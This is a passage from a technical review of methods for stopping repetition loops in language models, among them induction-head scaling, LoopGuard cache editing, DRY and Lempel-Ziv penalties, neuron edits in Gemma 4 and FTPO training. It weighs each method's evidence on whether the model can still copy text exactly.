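If the logit is 10 in the original text, 2 in the altered text and 4 with the head restored, the head's importance is 2/8, or 0.25. Wang and colleagues treated the top 2% of heads as induction heads. They measured how far these heads dominate with what they call the toxicity ratio:

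ratio = (total importance of the induction heads) / (total importance of all heads)

Both totals use absolute values. If importance adds up to 0.9 for the induction heads and 0.3 for the other heads, the ratio is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. The researchers call any ratio of at least 0.65 toxic.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply when the model had to repeat a token 512 times, but stayed fairly low on two sets of exam questions. The model's uncertainty about the next token also fell more than five times as fast when the ratio was at least 0.65 as when it was below 0.5.

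This test doesn't separate loops from useful copying. The researchers tracked the ratio over 512 new tokens in a task that called for 512 repeats, so the model was mostly doing what the prompt asked. A high ratio may only show that the model is copying. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that uncertainty must collapse once induction heads dominate, but it assumes that the model was maximally uncertain one token earlier. A model in the middle of a repetition is far less uncertain than that.

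### Suppression that grows with the length of the answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy divides each induction head's output by a number that grows as the model generates:

new output = original output / log(t + c)

Here t is the number of the current token in the answer, and c is a constant the researchers set to 2. With natural logarithms, the heads keep 1/ln(3), or about 91%, of their output at the first token. The table shows how this share falls as t grows, and what happens with the two other values of c they discuss.

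| Token in the answer | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144% | 91% | 42% |
| 10 | 42% | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% | 21% |
| 512 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The researchers report that c = 1 controls repetition too weakly and that c = 10 impairs in-context learning, but they give no few-shot scores for any setting. The three settings are almost identical by the hundredth token, so any difference between them must come from the start of the answer.

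The formula weakens the heads whether or not the model is looping. The heads still have about half their strength when a loop begins at the fifth token, but only 13% when a model quotes a contract after 2,000 tokens of correct reasoning. Few-shot tests with one-word answers would probably miss most of this damage, because they end while the heads are still close to full strength.

The table below compares the remedy with two simpler ones on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Perplexity comes from separate tests on stories, technical writing and dialogue.

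| Scaling of the induction heads | Output kept at token 100 | Repeats when 512 were requested | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Uncontrolled | 2.21 |
| Divide by log(t + 2) | 22% | 118.9 | 2.25 |
| Divide by t | 1% | 186.7 | 2.27 |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 50% | Ran past the limit | 2.31 |

Wang and colleagues write that the model follows requested counts accurately up to 512 with their scaling. Their own figure of 118.9 contradicts this, since it is less than a quarter of 512. If that figure is right, the method made the model stop too early instead of too late, which is a loss of useful copying. They rank their scaling above division by t, even though division by t came closer to 512.

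Dividing the heads' output by t almost eliminates it by token 100, yet the model repeated the token more often than it did under the milder logarithmic scaling. So weakening induction heads further doesn't always reduce repetition. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents the theory alongside evidence for another kind of loop that doesn't use these copying circuits. Scaling the heads might not affect such loops.

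The small rise in perplexity is weak evidence about copying, because the researchers measured it on generated text. They also report no random control. They acknowledge that suppressing induction heads could weaken in-context learning.

### Detecting a loop

To suppress copying only during loops, a system needs a rule for recognising them. Lazaridis and colleagues use a strict rule that counts an output as looping if it ends with a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row. They use the rule only for counting, and their edits to the model are always on. The rule would miss the constellation list but flag a short chorus written three times in a row at a user's request.

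*Circular Reasoning* tests an earlier warning for reasoning models, which often repeat an idea before they repeat its wording. A classifier gives each sentence a score based on the model's final-layer activations, with higher scores for sentences that resemble those in loops. The method then keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + score − normal score)

One unusual sentence raises the total only briefly, but a series of them pushes it up. The method gives a warning when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

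Across eight models, this detector caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, typically 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. About half of the test outputs looped, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers would loop. A detector that catches 75% of loops and has a 30% false-alarm rate would catch 15 of them and interrupt 294 normal answers. The false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary prompts, since the tests used long calculations and logic puzzles chosen to provoke loops.

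The method ignores loops of digits, because calculations often need repeated digits. It therefore avoids the cases in which loops and correct output look most alike. The experiments tested only detection, so they don't show what intervening at the moment of warning would do.

### Editing the stored context

*LoopGuard*, published in April 2026, detects when a model is looping and intervenes in its key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. During a loop, the cache fills with near-identical entries, which attract more and more attention. LoopGuard deletes many of them and leaves the attention heads unchanged.

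The detector examines the last 256 tokens and looks for three warning signs:

- Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct.
- A standard compression program can shrink the text to less than 12% of its size.
- The model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row.

At least two of these signs must be present, and the text must either have gone several steps without new material or end in a short repeating sequence. LoopGuard can't act during the first 64 tokens, and it waits at least 32 tokens between interventions.

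When it acts, it keeps the first 32 tokens, which usually contain the instructions, and an evenly spaced sample of the older text. It also keeps some recent tokens but leaves out the repeating part. If the loop soon returns, it keeps even less of the recent text.

The researchers tested LoopGuard on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with two sets of prompts designed to cause loops. One set asked for a structured list of the people, places and organisations in a messy transcript. The other told the model to interpret a story, correct itself, expand its interpretation and start again. The table gives the percentage of outputs that looped.

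| Prompts and model | Full cache | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 1.3 |
| Lists, Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 1.7 |
| Stories, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5 | 2.7 |
| Stories, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7 | 2.3 |

These reductions are very large, but the definition of a loop favours LoopGuard. An output counted as a loop only if it had few distinct tokens, compressed well and reached at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed. The detector uses the first two of these criteria, with the same thresholds. An output that looped for 1,000 tokens and then stopped would not count. The researchers also don't report whether the lists were correct, so the model may have escaped the loop by leaving out or inventing entries.

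The best evidence for waiting comes from a comparison of different triggers.

| Trigger | Outputs that looped | Interventions per output | Interventions that came early |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 0 | – |
| Always-on deletion | 79.8% | 12.5 | 57.6% |
| High confidence only | 35.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% |
| Full LoopGuard trigger | 1.3% | 4.8 | 1.7% |

Always-on deletion intervened more than twice as often as the full trigger but left most loops in place, so good timing seems to make the intervention more effective as well as less frequent. Even with the full trigger, LoopGuard usually had to intervene three to five times per output.

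The only test without loop-inducing prompts used questions that require several facts from a long text. LoopGuard's F1 score was 53.6, compared with 50.5 for the full cache. The researchers suggest that deleting distracting text helped. But answers to such questions are usually only a few words long, and LoopGuard can't act in the first 64 tokens. The paper doesn't report how often it acted, but if it never did, the scores should have been the same.

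The researchers did not test exact copying or few-shot learning, and there are two reasons to expect some harm. One is that the detector can mistake correct repetition for looping. If a user asks for a row of 300 zeros separated by commas, the correct output has only two distinct tokens, compresses very well and soon becomes highly predictable, so it would set off the detector.

The other is that even a correct intervention deletes material the model may need later. The experiments limited the cache to 1,024 tokens, while the list prompts averaged 3,853. After an intervention, the model can attend to just over a quarter of a list prompt of average length, with gaps throughout. It could break out of a loop and then be unable to quote the next name on the list. Worked examples in the prompt could also lose their labels.

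### Penalising tokens that extend a repeat

Another approach changes only the choice of the next token, leaving the circuits and the stored context alone. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) evaluated DRY, a method that several popular programs for running language models already include. Unlike an ordinary repetition penalty, DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that the model is already repeating.

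Suppose "lamp river seven glass" appears earlier and the text now ends in "lamp river seven". The last three tokens match, so DRY lowers the logit of "glass". The penalty depends on the length of the match, n:

penalty = 0.8 × 1.75^(n − 2), for matches of at least two tokens

Weidmann and colleagues used these settings in their main tests. They give a penalty of 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 2.5 for four and 23 for eight. Matching stops at "breakers" such as line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, which protects speaker labels and other formatting. A single recurring name incurs little or no penalty, so DRY should be less prone to errors like the Rust command that a repetition penalty corrupted.

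The main experiment used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and nine types of prompt. Weidmann and colleagues measured the share of generated tokens that extended an earlier sequence of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens that extended a repeat |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% |
| Placebo | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty (for any earlier use) | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty (grows with each use) | 9.7% |
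| Ordinary repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any four-token sequence | 4.3% |

DRY cut the rate by 47%. The placebo, which penalised random tokens as often as DRY intervened, made almost no difference, so merely disturbing the model's choices doesn't explain the result. But the placebo was a weak control, because most tokens have almost no chance of appearing and penalising a random one usually changes nothing, while DRY often penalises the model's top choice. A stricter placebo would penalise tokens that are as probable as the ones DRY penalises but don't extend a repeat.

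Weidmann and colleagues then tested two larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-120B, both compressed to save memory. DRY lowered the rate from 8.8% to 4.2% in the 70B model and from 7.6% to 3.9% in the 120B model. An ordinary repetition penalty lowered it only to 6.5% and 5.8%, respectively.

They measured general ability only in the 70B model, using MT-Bench (conversations rated out of 10), MMLU (exam questions with five worked examples) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

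| Method | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary repetition penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated sequences | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

DRY removed more repetition than the ordinary penalty and did less harm, but these measures hardly test copying. MMLU answers are usually a single letter, and the colon in "Answer:" is a breaker, so DRY has little chance to interfere. There is also no zero-shot MMLU score for comparison.

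Two sets of prompts did require repetition. One asked for exact copies, and the other for things such as refrains and repeated labels. Weidmann and colleagues report that DRY reduced repetition on both and count this in its favour. But nearly every token of a perfect copy extends an earlier sequence, so less repetition could mean that the model stopped copying correctly. They don't report how accurate the copies were.

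### How DRY can break a quotation

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for the exact wording of the clause "The tenant shall return all keys to the landlord before noon". The model has correctly written "The tenant shall return all keys" and gives "to" a probability of 99%. If each word is one token, the last six tokens match the contract, so DRY subtracts about 7.5 from the logit of "to". This divides its odds by roughly 1,800 and lowers its probability to about 5%. The model will probably write something else, such as "and", and misquote the contract.

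Quotation marks don't prevent this. As breakers, they stop a match from extending back past the opening mark, but a new match begins with the words inside. Line breaks also restart the match, so short lines of code may be repeated intact, but a long function call can collect a large penalty before it ends. In one test, DRY penalised a necessary formatting token at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them. Breakers help, but a list of punctuation marks can't identify every passage that the user wants repeated.

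DRY can block a correct quotation, yet it would do little to stop the loop in the constellation list. Each new number interrupts the match, so "Volans" would receive at most a small penalty even after dozens of repeats.

A gentler penalty can reduce the harm to quotations. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) also penalises tokens that extend a match, but its penalty is capped and fades with distance from the earlier passage. At the paper's settings, the penalties on two tokens can differ by at most about 2.7 logits. In the contract example, "to" would keep a probability of at least 87%, so greedy decoding would still copy it. With random sampling, an error risk of up to 13% at each token could still ruin a long quotation.

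In tests on two reasoning models, this penalty almost eliminated loops without lowering scores on science and maths questions. The ordinary repetition penalty left loops in up to about 4% of outputs. Ginart and colleagues did not measure copying accuracy, and they acknowledge that results might be worse when a model is asked to write the letter "a" 100 times.

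## Can small permanent weight changes remove loops and spare copying?

Small permanent changes to a model's weights can remove many of its loops, but researchers have barely tested whether these changes spare copying. In the most detailed study, edits to four models cut loops in 384 outputs from 46 to 12, with no detectable loss on standard benchmarks. The study did not measure exact copying or how much the models gain from worked examples, and some of the edited models finished fewer answers.

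### An early attempt in translation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, looked for repetition neurons in LLaMA2-7B as it translated between English and either German or Chinese. With one example in the prompt, the model got stuck repeating itself in only 0.2% to 1.5% of translations, but those translations scored far below the rest.

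The researchers estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of a repeated passage. They then excluded neurons that also ranked highly when the passage first appeared. This distinguishes repeating a phrase from writing it for the first time, but like Hiraoka and Inui's method, it doesn't distinguish a loop from a quotation.

Zeroing the top five neurons for Chinese-to-English translation cut the repetition rate by only 9%. When Wang and colleagues zeroed only neurons that they had found in all four translation directions, the rate fell by 19% to 39%, and BLEU changed by less than 1%. The largest cut was from about 0.18% of translations to 0.11%, because repetition was already rare. They did not test exact copying, and every prompt in the repetition test had one example, so the results don't show whether the edit changed how much examples help. They zeroed the neurons while the model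 ran, but setting the neurons' output weights to zero would have had the same effect.

### Lists that trap Gemma 4

Lazaridis and colleagues edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models. They began with eight prompts that ask for lists, such as the episodes of *Firefly* or *The Wire*, the 151 original Pokémon, or every US president. Each model answered each prompt eight times with its thinking mode on, so that it reasoned before answering, and eight times with it off. This produced 128 outputs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long.

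The models looped in two ways. In a tight loop, a model repeats the same short sequence word for word. In a soft loop, the numbering continues but the entries all become the same, as with Volans in the list of constellations. The researchers used a strict rule to detect tight loops and another rule for soft loops, which flags four consecutive lines that are identical apart from numbering, capitals and spacing. In a check against human judgements of 81 outputs, 88% of flagged outputs were repetitive, and the rules flagged 82% of the repetitive ones.

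### Finding and editing the neurons

The researchers scored neurons by how much each one supported the next token of a loop:

score = −Σ (activation × effect of a small rise in activation on the log-probability of the loop token)

The sum runs over positions in the text. The score estimates how much the log-probability would change without the neuron, so a negative score means the neuron supports the loop. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at one position, and each extra unit raises the log-probability by 0.1, that position contributes −0.2 to the score.

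The researchers used these scores only to find candidates. They chose the final edits by generating complete answers and counting loops, because the layers that produced the repeated word weren't always the best ones to edit. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 produced the repeated constellation, but removing neurons from layer 15 made the model switch to a different one. The most useful neuron was in layer 10, although zeroing it changed the word's probability by less than 0.0001 at the position they tested. The researchers suggest that its small effect builds up over hundreds of tokens.

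| Model | Edit | Loops in 128 outputs used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron's output and triple another's | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Zero three neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Disable three experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | Zero 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

Each layer of the 26B model has 128 feed-forward networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The model used each of the three chosen experts for under 6% of tokens before the loop that the researchers examined, and for over 60% during it.

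The 31B edit needed so many neurons partly because different prompts depended on different neurons. With thinking on, removing only neurons that ranked highly for both *The Wire* and *Firefly* left at least 9 loops in 64 outputs, whereas removing the combined top neurons from the two prompts left none. Even two loops on the same prompt in E4B shared only about 10% of their top 100 neurons on average. These differences are evidence against a single loop circuit that one edit could remove, and a new kind of prompt might require a new edit.

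### Results on new prompts

For the main test, Lazaridis and colleagues kept the edits unchanged and generated new outputs from six prompts. Four were reworded versions of the prompts that had caused loops, and two asked for new lists (the US states and the chemical elements). They compared each edit with five random edits to the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers. The table gives the percentage of outputs that looped.

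| Model and mode | Unedited | Random edits, average | Chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, thinking off | 12.5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| E2B, thinking on | 0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| E4B, thinking off | 18.8 | 17.1 | 0 |
| E4B, thinking on | 18.8 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| 26B, thinking off | 8.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 26B, thinking on | 10.4 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 31B, thinking off | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 31B, thinking on | 27.1 | 17.5 | 6.3 |

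The chosen edit outperformed all five random ones in E4B in both modes, in E2B with thinking off and in 31B with thinking on. In 26B, it did no better than some of the random edits. Random edits produced almost half of the reduction in 31B with thinking on, so part of the benefit there may come from any disturbance to the model. Even where the chosen edit did clearly better, changing random neurons may have been a milder intervention than the chosen edit.

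The overall reduction is also less certain than 384 outputs would suggest, because outputs from the same prompt tend to behave alike and every loop came from the four reworded prompts. Treating each output as independent, the researchers estimated that the E4B edit reduced the loop rate by 16.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 25.0. When they also allowed for the choice of prompts, the interval widened to −2.1 to 49.0. Across all four models, the reduction was 8.9 points, with an interval of 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each model alone included zero. The edits probably reduce loops on prompts like these, but the experiment can't show how well they work on other tasks.

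### Why the single-neuron edit did worse on new data

Reversing the output of one layer-10 neuron removed all 13 of E2B's loops in the outputs that the researchers used to choose the edit. On 96 new outputs, it reduced loops only from 6 to 4. It stopped five loops and started three others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A drop like this is likely when researchers try many edits and keep the one that does best on the same outputs. Suppose they try 20 edits, each with an 80% chance of stopping any given loop. A particular edit has about a 5% chance of stopping all 13 loops, but there is about a 68% chance that at least one of the 20 will. An edit that stopped all 13 would still leave about a fifth of the loops in new text, even if it caused no new ones.

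The selection set was also narrow. Twelve of its 13 loops came from the constellations prompt, so an edit could score perfectly by disrupting one list. The two-neuron version did better on new outputs, reducing loops from 6 to 1, but it had other drawbacks.

### Shorter lists in the smallest model

With thinking on, 33 of 48 E2B outputs ended naturally after the two-neuron edit, down from 44 before it. The lists also had 13 fewer distinct entries on average, mainly because the model gave fewer chemical elements and Pokémon. The unedited model had no loops in this mode, so the edit only made the outputs worse. With thinking off, the edit removed all six loops and hardly changed the length of the lists.

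General damage doesn't fully explain the loss. With thinking on, 88% of outputs ended naturally after random two-neuron edits, compared with 69% after the chosen edit. The chosen neurons may also affect how the model works through a long list when it isn't looping. But reversing one neuron and tripling another is more drastic than removing them, so the result doesn't show that either neuron is necessary for handling lists.

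The other three models listed about as many correct items after editing as before. The clearest example is the list of US states, which was complete in 127 of 128 outputs across the edited and unedited versions of all four models. At most one edited output was incomplete, so the edits didn't stop the models from continuing a regular format or from writing "New" four times in a row for different states. But the models recalled the names from training, and each name appears only once, so the test is weak evidence about copying an unfamiliar list from a prompt.

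### Endless self-correction

Removing loops can leave a model stuck in another way. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer outputs of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the edited 26B and 31B models often kept expressing doubt about the same fact and revising it without settling on an answer. For example, the 31B model might keep returning to the title of one episode of *The Wire* for thousands of tokens. The loop detector missed many of these cases because the wording kept changing.

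The table shows what happened in 48 outputs per version, with thinking on and three prompts that often cause this problem.

| Model | Loops | Endless self-correction | Natural endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both edits reduced loops, but fewer outputs ended naturally. The researchers suggest that the models didn't know the facts well enough to finish, which suppressing repetition can't fix. E2B and E4B didn't have this problem, and at least 46 of their 48 outputs ended naturally in every long test.

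The 31B edit may also have removed a useful kind of repetition. When listing the constellations, the unedited model often ended by going through the alphabet and writing "none" beside each letter that had no entries. The loop detector wrongly counted some of these checks as loops. With a 4,000-token limit, the unedited model completed the list in five of eight attempts, while the edited model usually skipped the check and completed the list only once. Eight attempts are too few to establish the cause, but they show that fewer loops can come with worse answers.

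The researchers also disabled experts in 26B that were active during self-correction, which removed late tight loops but caused new loops in five of eight Pokémon lists. They suggest that these experts help with checking in general.

### Few-shot learning and exact copying

The benchmarks show no sign of serious general damage. Scores changed by −0.9 to +2.0 percentage points on five benchmarks covering instruction following, truthfulness, science questions and school maths. On three others that the researchers had not used to choose the edits, changes ranged from −3.4 to +4.0 points, and none was statistically significant. These three had only 500 questions each, so they could miss a moderate loss. For instance, E2B's score on BoolQ fell by 3.4 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +1.6.

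Lazaridis and colleagues don't say whether any benchmark prompts contained worked examples, and they don't compare few-shot with zero-shot scores, so they didn't test few-shot learning as a separate ability. They didn't test exact copying either. The study leaves more uncertainty about few-shot learning than the work on silencing middle-layer neurons, which included tasks that a model can learn only from the examples in its prompt.

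### The Rust program

The closest thing to a copying test is the Rust program that a strong repetition penalty had broken. The prompt asked for a complete program to monitor an AI server, and the code must reuse its own names and standard commands over thousands of tokens. The researchers ran the prompt 30 times at each setting.

At a penalty of 1.30, only 8 of the unedited E4B model's 30 programs passed, but at 1.15, all 30 did. The edited E4B model's programs also all passed, both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.15. However, a program passed if it ended naturally or still looked like ordinary Rust at the length limit. It didn't have to compile, so the test could have missed a wrongly copied variable name.

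If a token has already been used and its logit is positive, the penalty divides that logit by a fixed number. Suppose `writeln!` is a single token that has already been used and has a logit of 20, while the invented `writable!` has not been used and has a logit of 16. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the logit of `writeln!` to 17.4, still above 16, but a penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 15.4, which makes the wrong name more likely. The 31B model wrote sound code even at 1.30, perhaps because its logits for the correct names lead by a wider margin, but the researchers did not measure this.

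### Can a small edit work without targeting copying?

An edit can reduce loops without acting on the parts that copy text. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which finished its reasoning within 4,096 tokens on only one or two of 500 maths problems. Syed trained a small set of weights on the model's own correct answers. Changing 140 weights raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.0%.

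Much of the effect seems to come from adding a nearly constant vector. Syed found that training only a few columns of weights in the first three layers worked as well as his larger edits, and this amounted to adding nearly the same vector at every position, regardless of the text. When he added three fixed vectors to the unedited model, its accuracy on 96 problems rose from 11.5% to 45.8%. This might leave copying intact because it doesn't remove any copying heads, but his maths and code benchmarks don't test that. The improvement also didn't carry over to code, where the model finished its reasoning on fewer problems than before.

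The number of changed weights does not reliably indicate how precisely an edit targets loops. With 1,398 weights, accuracy was 42.9% when they were chosen by their gradients and 16.3% when they were chosen at random. With 139,750 weights, still only 0.016% of the model, random positions worked about as well as chosen ones after training.

An edit by the AI model GPT-6 Astra depends more on the text. It reverses and amplifies a signal from 64 neurons in each of two layers. Syed found that this signal was 40% to 56% stronger in looping text than in finished answers, so it is associated with loops but also occurs without them. *Keel* (2026) found similar directions with a better contrast, between repetitive reasoning and normal reasoning that contained the same tokens. Removing these directions reduced loops, and amplifying them made loops worse. Unrelated directions of the same size did not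 reproduce the reduction. Testing whether the directions also serve useful copying would require a comparison with correct quotations.

### Training the model where loops begin

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) describes Antidoom, a method that trains a model to choose a different token at the point where a loop begins. The model generates answers until enough of them loop. A detector finds passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat becomes the rejected token, and up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point become the preferred tokens.

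The training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), comes from *Antislop* (2025), which used it against overused phrases. It raises the preferred tokens above the rejected one and holds the other logits close to their original values. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives this loss for each preferred token:

loss = w × ln(1 + e^(2 − Δ))

Here Δ is the preferred token's logit minus the rejected token's. The weight w is 1 while the preferred token is behind and shrinks to zero as its lead grows to 2. If the preferred token is behind by 1, the loss is about 3.05. If it is ahead by 1, w is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.66. Once it is ahead by 2, training stops increasing Δ.

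FTPO can remove nearly all detected loops. Liquid AI reports that the loop rate in Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. In six *Jais 3* models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, the average rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2%. Neither evaluation measured copying accuracy.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared FTPO with a direct edit that reversed 100 neurons in layer 12. They tested both on 400 new prompts, chosen because similar prompts made Qwen3.5-4B loop. They counted loops with their own detector and the Antidoom detector, which also finds longer repeated passages.

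| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, their detector | Loops, Antidoom detector | School maths (GSM8K) | Choosing what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74 | 181 | 88.2% | 80.4% |
| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 95.2% | 86.6% |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8% | 83.8% |
| FTPO, full epoch | 23 | 26 | 15.4% | 31.0% |

The early version of FTPO removed every detected loop and kept its scores on all seven benchmarks close to or above the original. Training for one full pass through the examples badly damaged six of the seven scores and brought some loops back. The WinoGrande score fell below the 50% that guessing would give, so the model may often have failed to produce a usable answer. Liquid AI warns that longer training tends to harm the model and create new loops, and recommends stopping when the preferred tokens beat the rejected one in about 35%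 of cases.

The method also depends on having enough loops to learn from. In E4B, the same procedure yielded only 2,080 training pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen. The trained model looped in 18 of 96 outputs, the same number as before training.

### Loops that stop but answers that don't

The early version of FTPO left no loops in the 400 outputs, but only 189 of them ended naturally before the 4,000-token limit, up from 95 with the original model. Of the 181 outputs that had originally looped, 68 finished and 113 were still running at the limit. The direct edit stopped 111 of those 181 loops, and 57 of the resulting outputs finished. Some of the unfinished answers may have been making progress, while others may have been stuck in endless self-correction.

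A longer token limit helps to tell these cases apart. *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (jiguack) describes an independent developer's test of Qwen3.5-9B on 153 maths problems, before and after FTPO training, with a 32,000-token limit. Before training, the model reached the right answer on 18 problems but kept rechecking it until it hit the limit. The training examples included loops of this kind. After training, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9% and the average output was about half as long, but 34% of outputs still looped.

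### What FTPO might do to copying

FTPO could harm useful copying because it trains the model against the token that begins a second copy of a passage, and quoting a document requires the same kind of token. The training examples come only from loops, so none of them rewards correct copying. Holding the other logits steady limits the changes at the start of each loop, but it doesn't directly protect the model's predictions when it quotes.

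A small experiment suggests the risk is real. In *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, Quazim0t0, another independent developer, reports testing FTPO on a model with only 86 million parameters. The table shows how the results changed as the developer loosened the constraint on the other logits. A higher reuse score means the model makes more use of relevant earlier text.

| Version | Loops | Reuse score | Change in perplexity |
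|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.076 | – |
| FTPO, tight constraint | 52% | 0.075 | −0.1% |
| FTPO, looser constraint | 24% | 0.010 | +5.8% |
| FTPO, loosest constraint | 10% | 0.000 | +15.4% |
| FTPO with training to preserve copying | 20% | 0.074 | +4.1% |

The version with the fewest loops had lost all measured reuse of context. The developer then added training examples in which the correct next token continued an earlier sequence, and penalised the model if that token no longer ranked clearly first. This removed more than two thirds of the loops and left the reuse score almost unchanged.

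The evidence is weak because it comes from one tiny model, with only 90 outputs per version, and the toolkit's documentation doesn't give the exact calculation for the reuse score. The result may not apply to larger models such as Qwen3.5-4B, which kept its benchmark scores after early-stopped FTPO. But those benchmarks could miss a similar loss in copying, which researchers could check for by asking the trained model to copy unfamiliar text. If copying had suffered, they could try adding examples of correct copying to the training.
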